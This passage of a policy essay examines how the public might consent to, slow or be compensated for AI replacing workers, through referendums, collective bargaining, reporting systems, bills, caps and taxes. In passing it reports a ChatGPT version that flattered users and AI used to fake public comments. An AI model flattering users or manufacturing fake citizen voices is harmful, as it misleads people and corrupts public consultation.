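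California has since passed a law meant to make the programme last. A bill on the programme would let leaders of the legislature and a member of the governor's cabinet choose its topics, and bar outside funders from influencing the choice, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That would protect the agenda from donors, but politicians could still leave out subjects they would rather avoid.

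Fake participants are a bigger danger for open consultations than for groups chosen by lot. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. AI makes fake comments cheaper to produce and harder to tell from real ones, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that it can "manufacture the appearance" of citizens' voices. A consultation on replacing workers with AI would need to check who was responding.

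AI companies have paid for some of the most careful consultations. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents, backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and nationally representative samples discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During the discussions they became open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

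The organisers asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, and none of the priorities they reported concerned whether companies should use agents to replace staff. The companies were free to ignore the results. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests they matched what the company already planned to do.

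Meta's earlier forum on chatbots was larger, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Its subject was again how the product should behave, in this case how chatbots should develop and interact with people. *Navigating the Future of AI* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) reports that people who used chatbots and people who did not generally moved towards each other's views, and that participants in every country rated the event at least eight out of ten.

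These forums can improve products, and they show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly. To measure consent, a company would have to ask people whether it should deploy the AI at all and promise to stop if they said no. A company that expects large profits from deployment has little reason to do that, so a government would probably have to run the vote.

### Bargaining at work

In *Will AI take everyone's job?*, Rougeot describes AI's effect on employment as the result of millions of separate choices by people and firms. Workers can sometimes negotiate those choices with individual employers. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that bargaining can influence staffing, surveillance and working hours as well as pay.

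A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them within a firm. In Germany, employees can set one up in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer must tell the council in advance about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on workers. The employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides cannot agree on this, a conciliation board decides.

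The council has less power over replacement. If a firm with more than 20 employees plans a major change that would eliminate many jobs, it has to negotiate with the council over whether and how to make it. The council can usually force the firm to accept a "social plan", which typically includes severance pay, but it cannot veto the change. Well under half of German workers have a works council.

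The courts also read these rights narrowly. In 2024 a works council asked a Hamburg court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court refused because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so the council's right over monitoring did not apply.

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers. It can go further than a works council because a union can strike. In 1960 Harry Bridges, who led the dockers' union on the US West Coast, used that power to negotiate one of the best-known agreements on automation. For decades the dockers had kept up work rules that required large gangs and repeated handling of the same cargo. The employers wanted to drop these rules and bring in machines.

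The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement let dock employers mechanize and change working practices in return for about $29 million over five and a half years. The employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of the changes. If the changes left these men short of work, a fund would guarantee them 35 hours' pay a week. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with $7,920, or take the money in monthly payments if he left a few years earlier. Union members approved the deal by roughly two to one.

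The dockers' vote was much closer to consent than using a chatbot is. They knew what they were agreeing to, had time to argue about it, and could have voted no without losing their jobs the next day. They also had bargaining power, because their union controlled hiring in every port on the coast and could close all of them at once.

But the vote did not include everyone who would be affected. Partly registered dockers, known as B men, took the leftover work and had neither a vote nor the pay guarantee. The young men who would have become dockers if the machines had not come had no vote or guarantee either. In 2026 AI is mainly affecting young people whom firms have not hired, and to protect its members, a union of existing staff would be tempted to give up the jobs those young people would have had.

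The dockers had agreed to mechanisation before anyone knew how far it would go, and they did not stay satisfied either. Trade grew so much in the 1960s that they hardly needed the pay guarantee, and the union gave it up in 1966 for larger retirement payments. Then containers moved much of the work away from the docks. In 1971 the dockers began a strike that lasted more than four months in total, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers.

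After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a six-year contract that raises pay by 62%, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and ties some new machinery to extra jobs. Bargaining includes only the union and employers. A critic could call the result capture, because importers and their customers pay for less efficient ports and had no vote. That is a reason for legislatures to limit what the two sides can agree to, not for leaving employers to decide alone.

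Bargaining also covers too few people to serve as a national procedure, since only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union. Union members have good reason to seek an agreement like the one in 1960 while a strike would still hurt their employers.

### Consent that the public can withdraw

The dockers' experience suggests that consent to automation should not be permanent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI in general, treating the consent of the governed as a continuing process. Citizens can shape what a government will do, judge what it is doing now, and revoke their consent. Most research on "democratic" AI covers only the design of a system, so people have no organised way to object once it is in use.

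Their remedy is to collect reports of specific experiences from the people a system affects. An administrator looks for patterns across many reports, and certain patterns lead to action. The American system for vaccine side effects already works like this. One report of heart inflammation proves little, but an unusually high number prompts an investigation. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no wider enforcement or legislation that came from those complaints.

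A project called FairFare collected ride-hailing drivers' pay records, which helped the drivers to organise and led to new legislation. A labour ministry could similarly collect reports from people who had lost jobs or hours after their employer brought in AI, and review its permission for driverless taxis if the reports passed a set level.

Raw counts of reports could mislead the ministry. Suppose 10,000 drivers in one city lose work and 2% of them report it, while in another city 2,000 lose work and a well-organised union gets 15% to report. The ministry receives 200 reports from the first city and 300 from the second, although five times as many drivers lost work in the first. To correct for this, it would have to survey drivers who had not reported. It should also run the reporting system itself, since Dai and colleagues warn that a company collecting reports on its own product may choose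 to ignore them.

Someone needs the power to act on the warnings that reports give. OpenAI could withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users about a week after they began to complain in April 2025, because it still had the old version. A city could not bring back its taxi drivers as easily, so it should first review robotaxis while most drivers are still working.

### Could AI agents speak for citizens?

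Nobody has time to vote on thousands of deployment decisions, so researchers have tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf against other agents. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

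Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than leaving everything to a single model. On average, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, even the people who took part directly were talking to four AI agents, so the experiment did not compare using an agent with talking to fellow citizens.

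The agents also had unequal influence. Anthis and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 discussions that agents held on behalf of simulated people, and found that an agent moved the result further if it was told to write at length, be less cooperative or ask for particular figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. Under such a system, a citizen who gave shrewder instructions or had a better model would have more influence than a neighbour, an inequality that equal votes prevent.

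The agents also agreed too readily at first. When they wrote policies in ordinary language, they agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions, so Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets to force a choice. A taxi driver and a robotaxi investor have conflicting interests, and a statement vague enough to satisfy both of their agents would not resolve that conflict.

Agents could still help people be heard. They could tell a citizen which of a thousand proposals affect her, or examine an employer's confidential automation plans. But a citizen who has briefed an agent on her general views has not approved every decision it reaches. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it, which for consent means that a person still has to cast the vote.

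### A usable test of "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence gives no procedure for showing strong public buy-in, so its supporters and the companies could argue indefinitely about whether that buy-in existed. A government could settle the question by deciding five things before it asked anyone.

A referendum needs a question that says what companies may do, on what scale and under what conditions. A yes to "Do you support AI?" would not authorise any particular deployment. A city might instead ask, "Should companies be allowed to run up to half of the city's taxis without drivers for the next four years, if they first pay into a fund for displaced drivers?" The question should also state what will happen if the answer is no. An assembly chosen by lot could draft it, and an independent body could test the wording on separate samples of voters. Britain's Electoral Commission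 tested the question before the 2016 referendum on the European Union, and got the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "remain" and "leave".

The question put to voters can describe a use of AI, such as carrying passengers. It should not name a model, because models change much faster than uses and a vote on today's models would soon be out of date.

The electorate should include the people a decision affects, as far as existing institutions allow. A city can vote on its taxis, but a national vote on superintelligence would authorise only what that country's law controls. Governments could add younger voters, as Austria did when it lowered the voting age to 16 in 2007. Workers abroad would still have to rely on compensation or a treaty.

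The threshold also needs to be fixed in advance. In 2005 nearly 58% of voters in British Columbia supported a new voting system that a citizens' assembly had designed, but it failed because the province required 60%. A minimum turnout can let opponents win by staying at home. In June 2025 four Italian referendums on workers' rights failed because only about 30% of the electorate voted and the law required more than half. A better rule would set a minimum for the number of people in favour. For example, a government could require support from 60% of voters and at least a third of the whole electorate, which a proposal with exactly 60% support would meet at a turnout of 56%.

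The law also has to say when firms need a vote. A trigger like Grove City's could allow small pilots by requiring approval only when a firm wants to automate more than a tenth of an occupation. To stop opponents from winning by delay, the law could also require the vote within a year of a firm's request, and let the firm expand a little further if the government missed that deadline.

Even a large majority can treat a small group badly. Taxi passengers will always outnumber taxi drivers, so the conditions should protect drivers whichever way they vote. The dockers' agreement is a good model because it paid for pensions and guaranteed incomes as part of the bargain, instead of promising them for later. Giving drivers a veto would go too far, since they could then hold out for almost any price. The question in a broader vote on AI could also exempt medical research for the sake of patients.

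Finally, the permission should expire. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, while leaving scientists free to study them. Parliament has extended the ban several times, so an expiry date does not guarantee a change of policy, but it does mean that somebody has to defend the policy again. When permission for robotaxis expired, the law could stop companies from adding more until a new vote, and give them a few years to withdraw their existing ones if voters said no. Companies would then know the risk when they invested.

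An expiry date would be of little use for superintelligence if nobody could switch it off. In that case, the public would need to be able to refuse at each stage of development, because a vote after launch might come too late.

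## Policy tools for setting the pace

If a public decided to slow automation, its government would need rules to make companies comply. American lawmakers have written several bills on advanced AI, but most concern safety and would let employers replace staff as fast as they liked. The rules that protect jobs are narrower, and some of the most useful examples come from other countries.

The tools are easier to compare when applied to one employer. Suppose a company plans to replace 1,000 call-centre workers with AI within a year. Employers already act on this scale; Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a report that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. If each call-centre worker earns $50,000 a year and AI can do the work for 30% of that, a ratio Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration, the company would save $35 million a year, minus the cost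 of fitting AI into its work.

### Bans and prior approval

A ban forbids companies from building or using a kind of AI system, while prior approval lets them go ahead once a regulator agrees. The main proposals in Congress, none of which is law, include a ban, prior approval, or an emergency power to stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Sponsors and status in early December 2026 | What it would do | Safety or jobs? |
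|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar; announced in September | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new agency has rules | Safety, though its definition might cover some labour-replacing systems |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; discussion draft | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards, allow limits on capability growth | Safety |
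| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff; introduced on 3 December | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Safety |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan; revised version of a July bill | Require safety plans and outside assessment, allow emergency orders | Safety |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

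The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the heaviest penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to a summary of the same name from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The summary does not mention jobs, but it defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at nearly everything. An AI agent as good as most office workers might qualify, and the bill bans deployment as well as development. The call-centre company could avoid that risk by using a model that handles only customer service. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

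Prior approval has had some unlikely supporters. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

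Under such a law, the developer needs a licence for the model, but the call-centre company can use it without permission. If approval took three months and the company was waiting for that model, it would lose $8.75 million in savings. It could avoid that loss by buying a model that is already licensed.

The FRONTIER Act is less demanding still. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving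 weapons, crimes committed by AI or loss of control. If 20,000 call-centre workers lost their jobs, their lost wages would also come to $1 billion a year, but would not count as property damage. The bill's supporters don't mean it to set the pace either. In a release from the office of Rep. Obernolte, who sponsored the July version, they promise to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The July version would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk, but the revised one, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, leaves stronger state laws in place.

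A government could require approval for layoffs instead of AI models. In the Netherlands, an employer that wants to dismiss permanent staff for business reasons generally needs permission from the employee insurance agency, UWV, and must show that it cannot place them elsewhere in the firm. The employer also owes each worker a third of a month's pay per year of service, which would total about $4.2 million for 1,000 workers with three years' service each. UWV accepts technological change as a reason for dismissal, so it would probably approve layoffs caused by AI. To slow automation, a parliament could let the agency refuse such dismissals or spread them over several years. The easiest way for an employer to avoid these limits would be to stop filling vacancies. If 40% of those 1,000 workers left each year, which is not unusual in call centres, the employer could cut 400 jobs in the first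 year without dismissing anyone.

### What a worldwide prohibition would involve

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition but doesn't describe how it would work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would impose one. The institute has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

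The treaty prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Training runs for some well-known models have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Inspectors could enforce these limits because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, since better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

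Scher and colleagues admit their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. They list mass unemployment among the problems a halt could help with, but their proposed treaty deliberately lets people keep using current AI. If today's models can already answer the company's calls, the treaty would not save any of the 1,000 jobs, though it would protect people whose work is still too hard for AI.

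### Caps on the growth of capabilities

A cap limits how fast models can improve. The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to propose one, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department, to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. The centre could also require developers to keep people involved in AI research, which would directly protect only AI researchers' jobs.

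The bill's sponsors describe their concerns as public safety, critical infrastructure and national security in a release from Rep. Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A cap could still delay job losses. Suppose today's AI can replace 600 of the 1,000 workers, and replacing the other 400 requires agents that can handle tasks four times as long. At METR's estimated rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, those agents would arrive in about seven months. If the cap allowed one doubling a year, they would take two years. The company would replace 600 people on schedule and the other 400 about 17 months later than without the cap, and would lose almost $20 million in savings.

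It might shorten that wait by training an existing model on recordings of its own calls, or by downloading a better model from a country without a cap. Capabilities are also hard to measure. METR's tasks come mostly from software, so a limit based on them might have little to do with how well a model calms an angry customer. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it gradually weakens as algorithms improve.

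The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's trend continued, the length of task that agents can complete would double five times before then, a 32-fold increase. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, a separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. A regulator would need that information to set a sensible cap, although collecting it would not slow anything.

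Governments can also restrict the data centres on which AI runs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in the Senate in March and which has not become law, would stop the construction of new ones until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. One condition for lifting the moratorium is that the public can approve or reject data centres locally, according to the bill's *Section by Section* summary (2026). Ireland already has a milder rule. After data centres reached 22% of the country's electricity use in 2024, Marciniak reports, it began requiring new ones to provide generating or storage capacity to match their demand.

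Making computing scarcer would protect the call-centre jobs only if AI became very expensive. Even if the price of AI doubled, the company would still save $20 million a year by using it, because the work would cost $30 million instead of $50 million.

### Automation taxes

An automation tax makes a company that automates work pay for some of the harm this causes other people. No federal law in the United States imposes one, and none of the four bills in the table would. In October 2025, Sanders' staff on the Senate's labour committee proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. The European Parliament had rejected the idea in 2017. South Korea introduced what many newspapers called the world's first robot tax that year, but it only reduced a tax break for investment in automation.

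Economists who support a tax disagree widely about its size. For the routine jobs of the 1980s and 1990s, Lehr and Restrepo set the rate at 7.5–10% of spending on the technology. The call-centre company would spend $15 million a year on AI, so it would owe between $1.1 million and $1.5 million, which would hardly change its plan. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want the company to pay for the sales that other firms lose. With their illustrative values and ten competing firms, the tax would be $15,750 for each worker replaced, or $15.75 million in all. The company would still replace workers if fitting AI into their work cost less than about $17,500 a year each, but it would keep the rest.

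The main theoretical objection comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should leave firms' choice of production methods untaxed, so that they produce as efficiently as they can, and tax people's incomes and spending to share the results. For example, each job preserved by the larger tax would cost the economy between about $1,750 and $17,500 a year in savings that the company no longer made.

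Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made more practical objections in 2017. He asked why a government should tax robots but not airport check-in kiosks, word processors or mobile banking, which also save labour. He also warned that a tax would drive production abroad. For example, the call-centre company could pay a foreign supplier per answered call. It would then own no AI and have no AI spending to tax.

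Supporters of a tax reply that Diamond and Mirrlees assumed a government that can tax different kinds of work at different rates, whereas real governments tax a former call-centre worker and a nurse with the same income alike. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a robot tax is worthwhile as long as workers who chose routine jobs before the technology arrived are still working, and should fall to zero once they have retired. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), also found a reason to tax robots, but showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads.

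Supporters can also point out that American tax law already favours machines over people. Ending that advantage would avoid having to define a robot, but it would do little to influence companies that rent AI by the month. Since 2025 American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, but companies that rent AI don't need this rule because they deduct the rent as an ordinary expense. Lower payroll taxes would affect their decisions more, because they would make each worker cheaper to keep.

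The reply is persuasive when the tax is small and temporary and the AI costs almost as much as the worker. It is much less persuasive when the AI costs a tenth of the wage, because the economy would lose a great deal for each job the tax preserved. Neither side has a good answer to the problem of foreign suppliers, unless the tax also applies to imported services.

### Notice and reporting

Since 1989 the federal WARN Act has required employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, whatever the cause. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay, which would come to about $8.2 million for 1,000 workers. Giving notice is much cheaper, and an employer could send the letters while it was still installing the AI, without delaying the layoffs.

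In March 2025, New York added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation or AI was a cause. By early 2026, well over a hundred employers had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require much more detail. Listed companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacated posts they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department would write rules to include some large private companies. The Senate referred the bill to committee. It is not law, but it is the clearest federal proposal about AI and jobs.

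If the company dismissed its staff in January, it would have to report this by 30 April, and the government would publish the figures by 30 May, months after the workers had gone. The bill would provide information about displacement without slowing it, although a regulator could use the figures to decide when to tighten a limit on the pace of deployment.

The reports would depend on the employer's judgement, because the bill counts only layoffs "substantially due" to AI and sets no penalty for an inaccurate report. An employer could attribute such layoffs to a reorganisation, while others might exaggerate AI's role. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

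Jobs that were never created are even harder to count. Chen distinguishes three ways AI can reduce workers' share of income: layoffs, lower pay and hiring freezes. Freezes probably come first and are the hardest to see. The Hawley–Warner bill counts an unfilled post only if somebody held it during the previous quarter, so a growing company that would once have hired 200 graduates, and now uses AI instead, would have nothing to report. So far, the losses young Americans have suffered seem to be of this kind.

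Government surveys could fill part of this gap. In March 2026 Warner and other senators asked for the main federal surveys of jobs and hiring to include questions about AI, according to the office of Sen. Warner (2026). Employers would have less reason to hide the truth in a confidential survey than in a company report that investors and unions might read.

### Rules that keep a person in the job

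The most direct way to slow the replacement of workers is to require a person on the job. The vetoed California bill on driverless trucks would have done this by law, and the East and Gulf coast dockers' contract does it by banning fully automated terminals. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City after failing to win enough support in the legislature. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has said he will not allow driverless cars because drivers would lose their jobs.

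Public money can carry similar conditions. US law bars ports from spending certain federal grants on fully automated cargo equipment if the transport secretary finds that the equipment would cause a net loss of jobs. A port can still buy the machines with its own money. The same condition could apply to companies that answer calls for Medicare or the tax authority, since the government could choose another contractor.

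A Spanish law of December 2025 entitles customers who phone a large company to speak to a person if they ask. The law gave companies a year to adapt. In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed a similar right in 2025. Their Keep Call Centers in America Act would let callers ask for a person based in the country, but Congress has not passed it.

If 40% of callers asked for a person, the company would have to keep about 400 of its 1,000 workers and would lose $14 million a year in savings. It would be tempted to keep far fewer and let callers wait until they gave up. Spain's law tries to prevent this by requiring companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Such a right protects jobs only as long as customers want to talk to a person, but few customers would miss the workers if they came to prefer the AI.

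A rule that requires a human worker, whether or not anyone wants one, can outlive its purpose. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas laws that required full crews, including a fireman, on many freight trains, although diesel engines had no fire to tend. Railways and their customers paid for the extra labour. Giving such a rule an expiry date, or applying it only to existing workers until they retire, would reduce the waste.

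### Paying for the harm

Amodei's June 2026 proposals include wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and help matching workers to employers. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions capital accounts for everyone as a possible measure. He writes that governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies", because AI's productivity gains would probably offset them.

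Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. By December, Congress had largely caught up on safety, since three of its four proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. None of the four includes the measures on jobs proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

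Amodei says the employment incentives could "slow or reduce" displacement, but they work in different ways. Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. It does not change the company's costs, so the company would replace its staff just as quickly. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 find work at $40,000 a year, and the insurance pays half of the gap for two years. Each would receive $10,000 over that time, or $7 million in total. The other 300 would get nothing until they found a job.

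The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for older workers displaced by trade, but the scheme has admitted no new groups since July 2022. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that it got people back to work sooner and probably paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits. Wage insurance works only if there are other jobs to take.

Retention credits slow deployment. If the government paid the company $15,750 a year for each worker it kept, the company would have the same reason to keep them as under the larger automation tax. But the government would pay out $15.75 million instead of collecting it. It would also have to pay employers who had no plan to replace anyone, because it could not identify them. Covering all of the roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives in the United States would cost about $44 billion a year.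 A pandemic credit for keeping staff attracted so many doubtful claims that the Internal Revenue Service stopped processing new ones in September 2023.

Income support would protect workers who found no other job. Paying the 1,000 workers 60% of their former wages would cost $30 million a year, most of the $35 million the company saves. Taxpayers could easily afford this for one company, but supporting a large part of the workforce would require the kind of growth that supporters of rapid deployment expect. Income support and wage insurance suit a society that wants automation to go ahead and is willing to pay the people it hurts, but not one that wants time to see what automation does.

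### When is a system labour-replacing?

Most of these tools have to separate AI that replaces people from AI that helps them, but inspecting the model does not show which it is. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. At that rate, 870 people could do the work of 1,000. With the same software, the employer could handle more calls, shorten everyone's hours or cut 130 jobs.

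A definition based on technical power would not help. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1. A threshold like that may be reasonable for the risk of biological weapons, but a model far below it may be able to answer questions about a phone bill.

Lawmakers could instead ask whether a person takes part in the work. The company might keep 50 employees, each supervising 20 AI conversations at once, and describe the AI as a tool for them. That description would be accurate, but 950 people would have lost their jobs. Driverless vehicles raise the same difficulty. The robotaxi company Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of the remote staff who advise its cars are in the Philippines. Remote staff abroad might therefore satisfy a law that required only "human oversight" of a taxi.

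Counting results works better than classifying software. A regulator could divide the hours worked by call-centre staff by the number of calls, and treat a sharp fall in that ratio as replacement. This would catch the 50 supervisors. It would not penalise a company that received fewer calls because it had made its bills clearer, since hours and calls would fall together, but it would penalise one that bought a better phone system. Many kinds of office work also have nothing as easy to count as a call.

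Even this measure would miss replacement by competition. A new company with 20 employees and extensive AI could win the contract from the company with 1,000, which would then dismiss its staff because it had lost a customer. The new company would not have replaced anybody. To count these job losses, a regulator would have to measure the whole occupation rather than each employer. A cap or tax could then apply to every supplier of call-centre services, based on a standard number of staff hours per thousand calls.

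Governments can count workers more easily than they can define AI. Payroll records show who works for a company and how much they earn, so governments can require layoff notices, offer retention credits and lower payroll taxes without defining a labour-replacing system. Inspectors can check whether companies honour a right to speak to a person by making a test call. An automation tax requires a definition for every industry it covers, and a general ban on labour-replacing AI would require one that worked for the whole economy. A government that wanted to slow replacement soon would therefore do best to start with taxis and call centres, where inspectors can count the rides and calls that no person handled, and to use policies based on payroll records elsewhere.
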